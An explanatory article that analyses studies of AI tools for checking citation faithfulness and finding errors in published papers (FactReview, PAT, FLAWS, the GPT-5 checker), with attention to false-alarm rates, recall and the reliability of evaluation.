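Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one test they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and in the other they replaced the researchers' notes with excerpts from the cited pages. Each change raised the supported share from about 64.5% to just under 70%. They call the improvement substantial, but each average has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

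The error labels are also imperfect. On 50 AI-Q sentences, the automated method chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time.

### How the rate depends on the checker

All these rates depend on who or what decides whether a source supports a statement. Goo, Kim and colleagues measured this effect in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (July 2026). Four open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families answered research questions, using the prompts of two literature agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and also without retrieval. Five checkers then judged the same citations. The most lenient found about 3% unsupported, and the strictest found up to 18%.

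Goo and colleagues had first tested the checkers on 208 labelled pairs of claim and passage from SciFact.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

They conclude that much of the rise from 3% to 18% consists of sound citations that strict checkers wrongly reject. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the SciFact results how much. If DeBERTa-NLI had rejected 75% of the sound citations in the agents' answers, it would have flagged far more than 18% of all the citations there. The agents' sentences were evidently easier to match with their sources. No person labelled those citations, so the true rate of unsupported citations is unknown.

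The checkers also disagreed about individual citations. Goo and colleagues compared three of them on 300 citations, using

agreement on flags = 2*b* / (*f*₁ + *f*₂)

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of citations that the two checkers flag as unsupported, and *b* is the number that both flag. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Pair of checkers | Flagged by each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags |
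|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI | 20 and 53 | 11 | 0.30 |
| AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 |

Agreement on which citations were supported was much higher, from 0.90 to 0.96, as one would expect when nearly all citations pass.

The three low scores have different causes. DeBERTa-NLI flagged four times as many citations as AttrScore-3B, so their agreement could not have exceeded 0.39 even if DeBERTa-NLI had flagged every citation that AttrScore-3B did. These two models differ mainly in strictness. AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations and could have reached an agreement of 0.79, so their score of 0.30 reflects real disagreement about which citations are bad.

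GPT-4o is old and the other two are small, but newer models also disagree. Leung and colleagues had eight models judge 624 citations in a report with planted errors, then compared the judgements with labels that six models had proposed and a person had reviewed. Pairs of models agreed on 77% to 94% of judgements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a pass in 28.4% of its judgements and GPT-5.4-mini in 49.2%. Most models caught the planted errors, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their statements.

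Errors of that size would change the results from *Cited but Not Verified*, which comes from the same team and uses a similar method. Suppose its judge rejected 30% of sound citations and accepted 5% of unsupported ones. If *p* is the true share of supported citations, the measured share is

0.70*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

For GPT-5.4, the measured share was 47.7%, which gives a *p* of about 66%. The 30% and 5% are assumptions, but they show that a strict judge could have caused many of the reported failures.

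A cautious alternative is to count only the citations that two checkers both reject. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of 2,000 statements by Reddit's AI search, one checker flagged 28.8%, another flagged 11.0%, and 8.7% were flagged by both. The true rate could still be lower, since two checkers can make the same mistake.

### A rule for catching a chosen share of unsupported citations

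Goo and colleagues do not try to find a perfect checker. They take an imperfect one and set its threshold so that it catches a chosen share of unsupported citations, for example 90%. The checker, AttrScore-3B, gives each citation a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the source is to support the statement. The method has three steps:

1. Collect *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
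2. Choose the share of unsupported citations that may slip through, α, and calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. Use the *k*th score as the threshold, and flag every new citation that scores at or below it.

As an invented example, suppose nine unsupported citations have these scores:

0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.31, 0.42, 0.60

For the checker to catch 80%, α is 0.2 and *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.42, so the checker flags everything that scores at or below 0.42.

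This works because the score of a new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions, provided the citation is of the same kind as the other nine. It can fall below their lowest score, in one of the eight gaps between scores, or above the highest. Eight of the ten positions lie below 0.42, so the checker has an 80% chance of catching the citation. A poor checker can also reach 80%, but only by flagging many sound citations.

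With fewer than 19 labelled citations, flagging everything is the only safe way to meet a 95% target. With nine scores, for example, *k* is 9.5 rounded up to 10, and there is no tenth score. The "+ 1" in the formula also matters when there are few labels. With 25 labels and a 90% target, the corrected rule caught 92%, while a simpler rule without the "+ 1" caught 85%.

When the checker flags a citation, the system looks for a better source among the passages the agent already had. If the checker accepts one, the system cites it instead. Otherwise, the system marks the citation as unverified and leaves it for a person to review. In one case, an agent wrote that unsupervised fine-tuning may need further alignment, but the cited passage only compared fine-tuning with retrieval. No other passage supported the sentence, so the citation was left for a person. Goo and colleagues found that flagged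 citations usually ended up this way.

### What the guarantee assumes

The rule assumes that the unsupported citations used to set the threshold resemble those it will later be used to detect. Its 90% guarantee is also only an average over many samples, so a particular threshold can catch less than 90%.

Goo and colleagues set their rule's threshold using 1,375 easy cases, in which a statement was paired with a passage that came from the right paper but did not contain the answer. The rule caught 90% of other such cases, as intended. It flagged about 3% of the citations in OpenScholar-style answers and 6% in PaperQA2-style answers, so a reviewer would have little to check.

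They then applied the same threshold to 71 SciFact claims paired with passages that contradict them. These scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.20 for the easy cases, because the passages were about the same subject as the claims. The rule caught only 37% of them. To catch 90%, they would have to raise the threshold from 0.42 to 0.83, and the checker would then flag about 46% of the agents' citations.

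Most of those flags would be false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 citations are unsupported and the rule catches 45 of them, then 415 of its 460 flags fall on sound citations, or 44% of all the sound ones. The 5% share of unsupported citations is an assumption, but even at 18%, the highest rate any of the five checkers reported, nearly 300 of the 460 flags would be wrong. Contradictions are an especially hard case, and Goo and colleagues expect real errors to fall between the two tests.

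They advise anyone using the rule to set a new threshold by labelling at least 200 flagged citations from their own system. But every flagged citation scored at or below the old threshold, so a threshold based only on those can't be higher than the old one, and the checker would still miss the unsupported citations it missed before. The labelled citations need to be a random sample of all the system's citations, which takes much more work. If 5% of citations are unsupported, people would have to check about 4,000 to find 200 unsupported ones.

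## False alarms and missed errors in published papers

Peer review misses many mistakes, and since late 2025 several teams have used language models to look for them in published papers. In this task the model selects what to report, so someone has to check every error it reports. Missed errors are hard to count because nobody has a complete list of the real ones.

### A GPT-5 checker for machine-learning papers

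In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker on 2,500 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. One GPT-5 call lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. A second GPT-5 call reviews the list, removes what it considers false alarms, and marks a mistake as "substantive" if it could change a result or mislead a typical reader. Both prompts instruct GPT-5 to ignore experimental design, novelty and writing quality. Checking a paper costs less than 50 cents.

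Some of the mistakes the checker found are serious. One paper includes a theorem that a certain kind of network always gives different outputs for different graphs. The checker objected that the proof treats two equal collections of values as if they matched node by node, and a human reviewer then built a counterexample. One graph has two unconnected nodes with the values 0 and 2, and another has two with the values 1 and 3. A layer of the network swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The network pools the values from before and after the layer, so it gets {0, 1, 2, 3} for both graphs, which disproves the theorem.

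Bianchi and colleagues measured precision by checking 316 flags from 60 papers, and they confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. The false alarms mostly came from unusual notation or from the software that converts a PDF to text. In one case the software lost a square root sign, so a correct rate of 1/√*n* reached the model as 1/*n*. In another it lost the indentation of an algorithm, and the model paired an "else" with the wrong "if".

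The 83.2% precision figure relies on the judgment of the researchers who built the checker, and they report no second opinion on each flag. They also drew the 60 papers only from those with at least one flag marked substantive, about 27% of the collection by their published rates. Precision on the other 73% is unknown and may well be lower, because those papers probably contain fewer real mistakes.

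To measure recall, the team planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of its own papers, six per copy, and ran the checker three times on each copy. The checker found 60% of the mistakes on average. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%), although a wrong equation number should be fairly easy to find.

The checker also proposes corrections. *To Err Is Human* claims in its abstract that the checker proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes, which is an overclaim. The team examined 240 confirmed mistakes, and the checker proposed fixes for 207 of them. Of those fixes, 157 were correct, which is 75.8% of the fixes but only 65.4% of the mistakes.

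One of the published fixes seems to miss an error. A paper defines the size of a matrix *M* as

‖*M*‖ = Σ *G*(*M*ⱼ − *M*ₖ), summed over all pairs of columns *j* < *k*

where *G* is a norm, a standard measure of a vector's length. The paper calls the result a norm too. The checker corrected two slips in the proof, and the human reviewer wrote that the proof was then correct. But a norm has to be positive for every matrix except the zero matrix, and this one is zero whenever all the columns are equal, for example when every entry is 1. The excerpt is a paraphrase, so the original paper may exclude such matrices. If it doesn't, the checker and the reviewer both overlooked the larger problem.

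### What it means to flag 99.2% of papers

The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers (99.2%). In August 2026, a Chinese news article, 程 (2026), *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reported in its headline that 99.2% of papers in top journals "have problems", although its text correctly describes the papers as flagged.

A flag on a paper carries little information when nearly every paper gets one. The checker reported 4.66 mistakes per paper on average. If 16.8% of those are false, each paper gets about 0.78 false alarms. Supposing that they fall at random, and as often on flawless papers as on others, the chance that a flawless paper gets at least one is

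1 − e^(−0.78) ≈ 54%

Most of the papers probably contain a mistake, because the same figures imply almost four real mistakes per paper. But Bianchi and colleagues found that most mistakes were minor, such as text that gives 500 training steps where a table gives 1,000.

They consider their counts conservative, since the checker misses mistakes as well as inventing some. Their own figures bear this out:

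real mistakes per paper ≈ 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

This assumes that the checker finds natural mistakes as often as planted ones, and that its precision is the same across the collection.

The reported rise in errors over time is less certain. Flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and they still rose when the checker read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices can't be the whole explanation. But the team did not measure precision for each year. The checker had no search tool and sometimes relied on information from GPT-5's training, as when it corrected the size of a dataset from 30 million pairs to 0.3 million. That training covers recent work less well, so the checker may raise more false alarms on newer papers.

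### Open models that find "clear errors" almost everywhere

In April 2026, Thelwall followed up his retraction test by giving the same three open models the full text of the test's roughly 34,000 articles from eight journals. He asked the models whether each article had "clear errors" in the design or application of its methods, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. The totals below are sums of his results for each journal.

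| Model | Usable answers | Answered "yes" | Range across journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33,879 | 99% | 97% to 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33,921 | 89% | 58% to 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 25,916 | 80% | 58% to 86% |

Thelwall looked at some of the errors reported in 30 articles. Some were false alarms, and others were real but trivial, such as "increasing" in place of "decreasing" or a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex for him to be sure about.

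Gemma 3 and the GPT-5 checker flagged almost the same share of papers, but the GPT-5 checker is far more useful. The prompts are probably a large part of the reason. Whether a formula is wrong doesn't depend on the reader's judgment, while someone could criticize the design of almost any study. Thelwall's prompt also asks for the yes or no before the description of the error, so a model that doesn't reason first must answer before identifying an error. Gemma 3, which has no separate reasoning stage, answered yes most often.

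The choice of model matters too. With the same prompt and humanities journal, GPT-OSS reported clear errors in 58% of articles and Gemma 3 in 97%. The second GPT-5 call presumably helps by removing weak flags, but Bianchi and colleagues don't report how many it removed or what the precision was without it. Neither study ran GPT-5 with Thelwall's prompt or the open models with a filter, so it is unknown how much each cause contributed to the improvement.

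### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Running a model several times and combining the results can find more errors, but the reader may have to look through many issues to find one critical error, as Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. If each run reports 10 issues and has a 10% chance of including a critical error, ten runs produce about 100 issues, of which on average one is the critical error.

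The reader can't count on finding even that one. The chance that at least one of the ten runs includes it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

so about a third of the time someone would read 100 issues for nothing. Raising the chance to 90% takes 22 runs and about 220 issues. Some issues will be duplicates and others will be real but minor, which makes the reading faster or more worthwhile, but most of the effort still goes into things that don't matter.

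Google's tool, PAT, tries to get the benefit of many runs without the long list. It works in four stages:

1. A "segmenter" agent divides the paper into groups of pages with a common theme, such as the proofs or the experiments. Groups can overlap.
2. The segmenter gives each group a computing budget, with more for dense or difficult material.
3. Review agents check one group each, with the full paper available as context.
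4. A final agent merges the reports, removes duplicates, and uses Google search to catch invented papers and theorems.

The team tested PAT on part of SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of 83 papers with errors that led to corrections or retractions. SPOT covers ten fields and includes many duplicated figures, so the team kept only errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science, which left 29 errors in 26 papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), while PAT found 26 (89.7%) using the same model.

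The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few errors, but a difference of ten is too large to attribute to chance. In one mathematics paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample to the main theorem.

Jayaram and colleagues also quote the best score from the original SPOT study, 21.1%, but warn that it isn't comparable. The original grader required close keyword matches with the reference description, while theirs accepts any logically equivalent description, and one of the researchers reviewed each grade. The 21.1% also probably covers all of SPOT, since no whole number of errors out of 29 gives that percentage. The rise from 21.1% to 55.2% therefore reflects a more lenient grader and perhaps an easier set of errors, as well as better models. Models were still unreliable in 2025, though. According to the project page,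 *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, the six models tested reported confidence close to zero on most papers, and their confidence was only weakly related to whether they found the error.

The SPOT test checks only whether PAT's report includes the known error and doesn't score the other issues in the report. As a result, the team that explained why long lists of issues are a problem published no precision figure for its own tool. This weakens the team's argument that a preprint server could have caught more than half of these errors with one model call per submission, because an author would still have had to pick out the real error from everything else the model reported. These errors were also public before the test, so Gemini may have learned of some in training.

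The closest thing to a precision figure comes from a survey. Google offered PAT to authors before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC in November 2025 and ICML in January 2026, and PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions.

| Response | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or all grounded (factual) | 55.8% | 64.8% |
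| Found a theory error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments as a result | not reported | 31% |

Jayaram and colleagues call the second row a strong positive result, which is generous given that more than a third of ICML respondents and over two-fifths at STOC did not consider the feedback even mostly factual. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% of the STOC respondents found the feedback helpful without finding it mostly factual. Feedback that includes false comments can still help, because an author who knows the proof can quickly dismiss a bad objection, and one good objection can save the paper. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, said PAT had found a "subtle though fatal bug" in his algorithm. A reader from another field would have more trouble telling that comment from the false ones.

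The survey respondents may not be typical either, since there were 857 responses for more than 4,700 submissions. The survey covers versions of PAT built on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, while the 89.7% comes from a later version built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That version may make fewer false statements, but no published figure covers both its recall and reliability.

### Planted errors and natural ones

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, November 2025) reports much lower recall. The benchmark consists of 713 papers from ICML 2025 with one planted error each. To plant an error, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 listed a paper's main claims, then rewrote passages so that one of the claims no longer held. Five models then read the altered PDFs, and each listed up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance. The table gives the share of planted errors found in the first one, three and ten passages.

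| Model | First | First three | First ten | Average length of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

The models that list the most passages find the most errors, so part of GPT-5's lead comes from listing more passages for the reader to check. When each model can list only one passage, GPT-5 barely beats Grok 4.

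GPT-5 found 60% of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues planted but only 39.1% of those in the study by Xi and colleagues. The two studies used different systems, and Xi and colleagues also deliberately removed easy errors. They had a model plant each error and then judge whether it was too easy. Next, they gave the altered text to a fresh copy of the model, told it that something was wrong, and discarded the error if the model found it. GPT-5 found 53% of the errors it was given at that last step, even though an earlier filter had already discarded most of the easy ones. Only 5% of the errors GPT-5 originally wrote survived to the end. The 39.1% therefore measures recall on errors chosen because a model had already missed them once, and it is weak evidence of how many ordinary mistakes GPT-5 would miss.

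Planted errors can also be easier to detect than natural ones. A model that plants an error changes a few passages and leaves the rest of the paper unchanged, so a careful reader may notice that a theorem no longer fits its proof or a total no longer fits its table. Authors who make a mistake usually believe what they wrote, and they write the rest of the paper to agree with it. If they mislabelled their data before the first experiment, every table could be wrong but still agree with the rest of the paper. Xi and colleagues required errors that a reader could detect from the text alone, which excludes errors like this.

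The papers also had mistakes besides the planted ones. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to limit this problem, but the GPT-5 checker reported an average of 5.9 mistakes per NeurIPS paper from the same year. A model that fills its list with real mistakes other than the planted one gets no credit for them. FLAWS also can't measure precision, because a passage that doesn't match the planted error may still be wrong.

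Tests based on natural errors are also biased. They can include only errors that somebody noticed, and authors retract papers for some kinds of error more often than for others. SPOT therefore leaves out errors that no reader has spotted, which are the ones a checker would be most valuable for finding.

Newer models do far better on known errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents a benchmark for economics papers that evaluate policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, the best models of February 2026 found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error. Recall falls when a paper has several, as most published papers probably do. The precision test used an older system, Codex 5.5.

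Clinical research gives a similar result. A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California tested 15 models on papers with 14 types of methodological error, according to a Russian news report (Гоменюк (2026), *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*). Some of the papers were trials published in 2026, included to reduce the chance that the models had memorized them. The models found 53% to 99% of the errors, compared with about 27% for human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, though the judges were two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5. The report gives no false-alarm rate, so a high score could also come from a model that flags nearly everything as an error.

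### Disputed errors in astrophysics

Claude Opus 5.5 also produced a much-shared list of 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers, which Casey Handmer published online in November 2026. The announcement described an audit of 50,000 papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that nearly all of them got only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism and retractions, which found very little. The 872 errors come from a closer reading of 659 papers.

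Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the reported errors in papers that Torrey knew. The first concerned simulations of how the chemical composition of galaxies changes over time. Opus 5.5 objected that the simulations match observations only if one mixes different calibrations, the formulas that convert measured light into chemical composition. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. The model's "correct" version relied on a single calibration that the field generally avoids. Torrey had no obvious reason to defend the paper, because he had co-written one of the studies that challenge its claim.

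A few examples chosen because they were familiar can't establish the precision of the whole list, and many of the 872 may be real errors. But the examples do show a weakness that a recall test can't detect. The objection about calibrations concerns how strongly the authors may word a result, which is closer to scoring an overclaim than to finding a mistake. Making that judgement requires knowing which methods astronomers trust.

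In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports a better experience using AI to check a few dozen papers in areas close to his own work. It flagged mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed all five. One was in his own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of a theorem misdescribes certain functions, in a calculation he had long doubted. Five is a small number, and he didn't search the unflagged papers for missed errors. Still, an AI checker can leave most papers unflagged, at least in mathematics, where a proof either works or doesn't.

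### When the reference is wrong

A checker that compares a paper with a standard reference relies on the reference being right. In August 2026, Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* reported that agents have started to find faults in reference databases as well as in decades-old papers.

Sources can disagree even on boiling points, which look like settled facts. Chemical Processing's *Double Check Your Physical Properties Data* compares three major references and finds that they differ on the boiling points of more than half of 73 common chemicals, often by more than rounding can explain. One of them, the CRC Handbook, even gives different values for the same compound under different index entries.

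Suppose a paper reports a boiling point of 118 °C and a handbook lists 80 °C. An agent that trusts the handbook will report an error in the paper. If the handbook is wrong, this is a false alarm, even though it cites a reputable source. Checking a second handbook helps only if its value wasn't copied from the first.

Predicting the boiling point from the molecule's structure is a more independent test. Qu, Kearsley and colleagues trained a neural network on experimental boiling points collected by the US standards agency NIST. The network uses a two-dimensional sketch of a molecule to predict its boiling point to within 6 degrees on average, and it also identified errors in the recorded data. If it predicted 116 °C for the invented compound, the handbook would be the more likely source of the error. It couldn't settle a disagreement of 3 degrees, which is smaller than its typical error.

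Wrong reference answers also distort tests of the models. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review answers marked incorrect on six benchmarks. In most cases the fault lay with the reference solution, the grader or the question. After the experts corrected or removed the faulty items, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one benchmark, HLE-Physics, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of that rise comes from dropping bad questions, but in many cases the model had been right and the answer key wrong. Similarly, some of the false alarms counted against error checkers may be real errors that the reference missed.

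## Deciding how much evidence a verdict needs and when a person should check

A checker that requires complete evidence leaves many sound claims undecided, while one that accepts partial evidence passes more faulty ones. Someone has to choose how strict the checker should be and which verdicts a person should review. The most useful figures for both decisions come from the 2026 test of FactReview on 300 papers. The team ran the system at several levels of strictness and had human reviewers work with its reports.

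### How FactReview reaches a verdict

FactReview gives each claim one of four statuses:

- Supported: the evidence covers the claim as stated.
- Flawed: the evidence demonstrates an error or a contradiction.
- Questioned: there is evidence for a specific concern, but part of the claim remains unresolved.
- Unverified: the evidence is too weak for any of the other three.

The difference between Flawed and Questioned matters to authors. If two reruns fail to reproduce a score and nobody knows why, as with the 3D city scenes, the score is Questioned.

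FactReview runs several separate checks on a claim. One searches the literature for work that could change the judgment. Another examines the assumptions and derivation of a theoretical claim, or whether an experiment supports the stated conclusion. If the claim attributes an effect to a particular component, this check requires a controlled comparison. When code is available, FactReview also inspects it and tries to run an experiment that tests the claim. Each check reports whether it found enough supporting evidence. A program then applies fixed rules to these reports to assign the claim's status.

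The rules include an adjustable threshold for "Supported". If *m* checks apply to a claim and *n* of them found enough support, the three settings are:

- Lenient: *n* ≥ 1
- Moderate: *n* ≥ 2*m*/3, rounded up
- Strict: *n* = *m*

A hypothetical paper claims that "adding component T cuts method A's error rate on dataset D by a fifth". Three checks apply: literature, experimental design and code. Published results confirm the error rate without T, and the code implements T as described. But each version was trained only once, so the design check can't determine whether the drop is due to chance. Because two of the three checks found enough support, the claim is Supported under the lenient and moderate settings and Unverified under the strict one. If the design check had instead found a second table in which T makes no difference, the program would have withheld "Supported" at every setting,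 because an unresolved contradiction rules out that verdict no matter how many checks find support.

This example also shows a weakness of counting. The design check matters most for a claim about what T does, yet the moderate setting accepts the claim without it. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) avoid this in *Knowing When Not to Answer* by having a model mark some conditions of a claim as critical. Their system supports a claim only if every critical condition has support, refutes it if the evidence contradicts any of them, and otherwise leaves it undecided. If "a controlled comparison shows the drop" were a critical condition, the claim about T would stay undecided.

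The published experiments don't show that the rule works, though it is sensible. On SciFact, a version that ignored the evidence and always declined to decide scored 100% accuracy with an average F1 of 0.333 across the three labels, which is possible only if every test claim had the same label. The second part of the method, abstaining when confidence is low, did badly on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. For all six models, dropping the least confident fifth of answers slightly raised the error rate among the rest. One reason may be that the confidence score comes from only the most clear-cut condition, so a claim can score high even if there is no evidence for its other parts.

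### False support and coverage

In FactReview's test, the reference labels mark 4,033 claims as sound and 3,050 as faulty (Flawed or Questioned). The next table gives each system's results, using the moderate setting for systems it applies to. Coverage is the share of sound claims that a system labels Supported.

| System | False support | Coverage | Faulty claims reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactReview | 6.8% | 77.6% | 76.4% |
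| Codex | 15.3% | 81.7% | 70.6% |
| Claude Code | 16.8% | 80.4% | 68.9% |
| One model call | 29.6% | 76.8% | |

Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 5.0 and the others on gpt-5.5, and newer models have since replaced both. In the table, the single call accepts about as many sound claims as FactReview does, but more than four times as many faulty ones.

Codex accepts more sound claims than FactReview, so FactReview's lower false support could be partly due to strictness. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because the lenient setting raises FactReview's coverage to 84.7%, above Codex's, with false support of 10.4%, still well below Codex's.

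The team also tested whether the program that assigns statuses makes a difference. They gave a model the complete rules and had it assign statuses using the same claims and evidence. False support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, and the share of faulty claims reported fell from 76.4% to 71.3%. Coverage rose to 80.9%, but the program at its lenient setting does better on both false support and coverage. The same threshold applied to the model's output, so the extra mistakes probably came from contradictions or scope mismatches that the model missed in its input.

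Fixed rules can't correct a model's misreading of a source, however. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure in which models propose quotations for and against a claim, a program confirms that the quotations are real, another model judges what each one establishes, and a program derives the verdict. With small open models and general claims, 77% to 81% of the definite verdicts were right. Replacing a single-model judge's verdicts with these improved every judge by 3 to 10 points, but also overturned four or five in every hundred verdicts that the judge had got right.

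Removing only FactReview's literature check lowered the share of faulty claims it reported by 14.6 points. Removing only its experimental design check nearly doubled false support, to 12.7%. But more checking isn't always better. On 60 papers, adding checks for secondary claims found slightly more faults but raised false support from 7.2% to 7.8% and lowered coverage by 1.5 points, under the same limits on time and text.

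On the same 60 papers, FactReview's false support rate was 7.2% with gpt-5.5 and 8.5% with Claude Opus 5.0, while a single call to either model had a rate of 27% to 30%. For models of that generation, the procedure mattered much more than the choice between the two models.

These comparisons may favor FactReview. Its own software proposed the candidate reference claims, which annotators then corrected and added to, so its wording is more likely to match the reference list. But the test counts a reference claim as Unverified if nothing in a system's output matches it, so poor matching would lower Codex's false support, not raise it. The bias could explain some of the gap in faulty claims reported. A fairer comparison for that gap uses concerns that human reviewers raised publicly about 222 of the papers. FactReview found 6.3 points more of those concerns than Codex did.

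The labels also limit how precisely anyone can measure a rate as low as 6.8%. Two annotators agreed on the status of 82.6% of 500 claims, and a third settled the disagreements. If one in twenty of the "faulty" labels were still wrong, and FactReview supported those claims as often as it supports other sound claims, about 118 of its 207 cases of false support would actually be correct verdicts.

### How many "supported" labels are wrong

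FactReview's 6.8% is a share of the faulty claims, not of the "supported" labels. If *f* is the share of claims that are faulty, *F* is the false support rate and *C* is coverage, then the wrong share of "supported" labels is

*fF* / (*fF* + (1 − *f*)*C*)

If a fifth of claims are faulty, FactReview's figure is 0.2 × 0.068 / (0.2 × 0.068 + 0.8 × 0.776), or about 2%. The table applies the formula to other cases.

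| System | 5% of claims faulty | 20% faulty | 50% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactReview | 0.5% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Codex | 1.0% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| One model call | 2.0% | 8.8% | 27.8% |

Even the single call looks trustworthy on papers with few faults, because there is little for it to get wrong. Someone who finds a checker's "supported" labels reliable on these papers has learned little about how well it will do on papers with more faults.

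The groups of papers in the test show the same effect. In papers accepted at the conference ICLR, FactReview labelled 795 claims "supported", of which 19 (2.4%) were faulty. In AI-generated papers, 65 of the 508 claims it labelled "supported" (12.8%) were faulty, partly because those papers had more faulty claims and partly because FactReview missed a larger share of them. The test as a whole probably contains more faulty claims than ordinary papers do, since the team favoured papers with many reviewer concerns and, in most papers, labelled only selected claims.

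These percentages also leave out 2,320 claims whose reference status is Unverified. A checker should abstain on these claims, but the published false support rate excludes cases where it labels them Supported. FactReview matched the reference status for 79.2% of claims, which roughly limits how many such mistakes it could have made. If that figure covers all 9,403 reference claims, at most about 340 of the Unverified ones received another status. If all of those were labelled Supported, the wrong share of Supported labels in the test would rise from 6.2% to about 15%, so the true share is somewhere between those two figures.

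### The cost of running code

Running code is FactReview's most direct check but its least dependable, since only 8 of the 28 papers with code yielded valid execution evidence. Missing resources affected 11 papers, software setup failures 9, and crashes 7. Of 56 planned experiments, 24 gave valid results without repair, and three rounds of repair added 7, 4 and 1 more.

Model calls cost $3.20 per paper on average, including $1.17 for the literature check. For the 14 papers with at least one completed experiment, the total cost averaged $14.40, mostly for computing time. That comes to about $25 for each paper with usable evidence, excluding spending on papers where no experiment finished.

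Across the 28 papers, turning off code execution raised false support from 6.5% to 8.0% and lowered coverage from 80.0% to 76.8%. Execution therefore prevented about 8 cases of false support and added about 22 correct "supported" labels. Because these gains are modest, it makes sense to run code only for a paper's central claims and to stop after two rounds of repair.

### Reviewers with and without a report

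In the human study, ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers under three conditions. A different student reviewed each paper in each condition.

| Condition | Reference issues found per paper | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 5.6 | 95.6 |
| Codex report | 7.1 | 33.7 |
| FactReview report | 9.4 | 24.8 |

The gain is large, although most of the time saving came from having any report at all. Timing started when the reviewer opened the paper, so it excluded the time FactReview spent preparing its report, which could be up to an hour. The figure of 5.6 issues may also understate how many good objections the unaided reviewers raised, because an objection counted only if it was on the reference list, which began with FactReview's own candidates.

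More seriously, the study measured issues found and time taken, but not how many of the system's mistakes reviewers passed on. A reviewer who copied every finding without reading the paper would have looked quick and thorough. *Autonomous Research Agents* argues more generally that if the record of human oversight contains only approvals and rejections, nobody can tell careful checking from rubber-stamping. In a separate part of the FactReview study, students who inspected the evidence accepted 84.6% of the findings that human reviews had lacked, compared with 72.9% for Codex. Roughly one in seven of these FactReview findings therefore should not go into a review as it stands.

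The students and FactReview also disagreed about how much evidence is enough. When the students assigned statuses before seeing any output, they matched FactReview on 61.5% of the claims that both had extracted. The students marked 53.6% of their claims Unverified, but FactReview gave a definite status to more than two-thirds of the Unverified claims that it had also extracted. Some of those verdicts were probably well founded, because FactReview could search the literature and run code, but others may have been overconfident. Experienced specialists could have judged better which were which. Students may also gain more from assistance than specialists would.

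### Testing a checker before use

FactReview's rates come from one version of the system, tested mostly on machine-learning papers. Anyone planning to rely on a checker should test it on their own kind of paper, using both sound and faulty claims.

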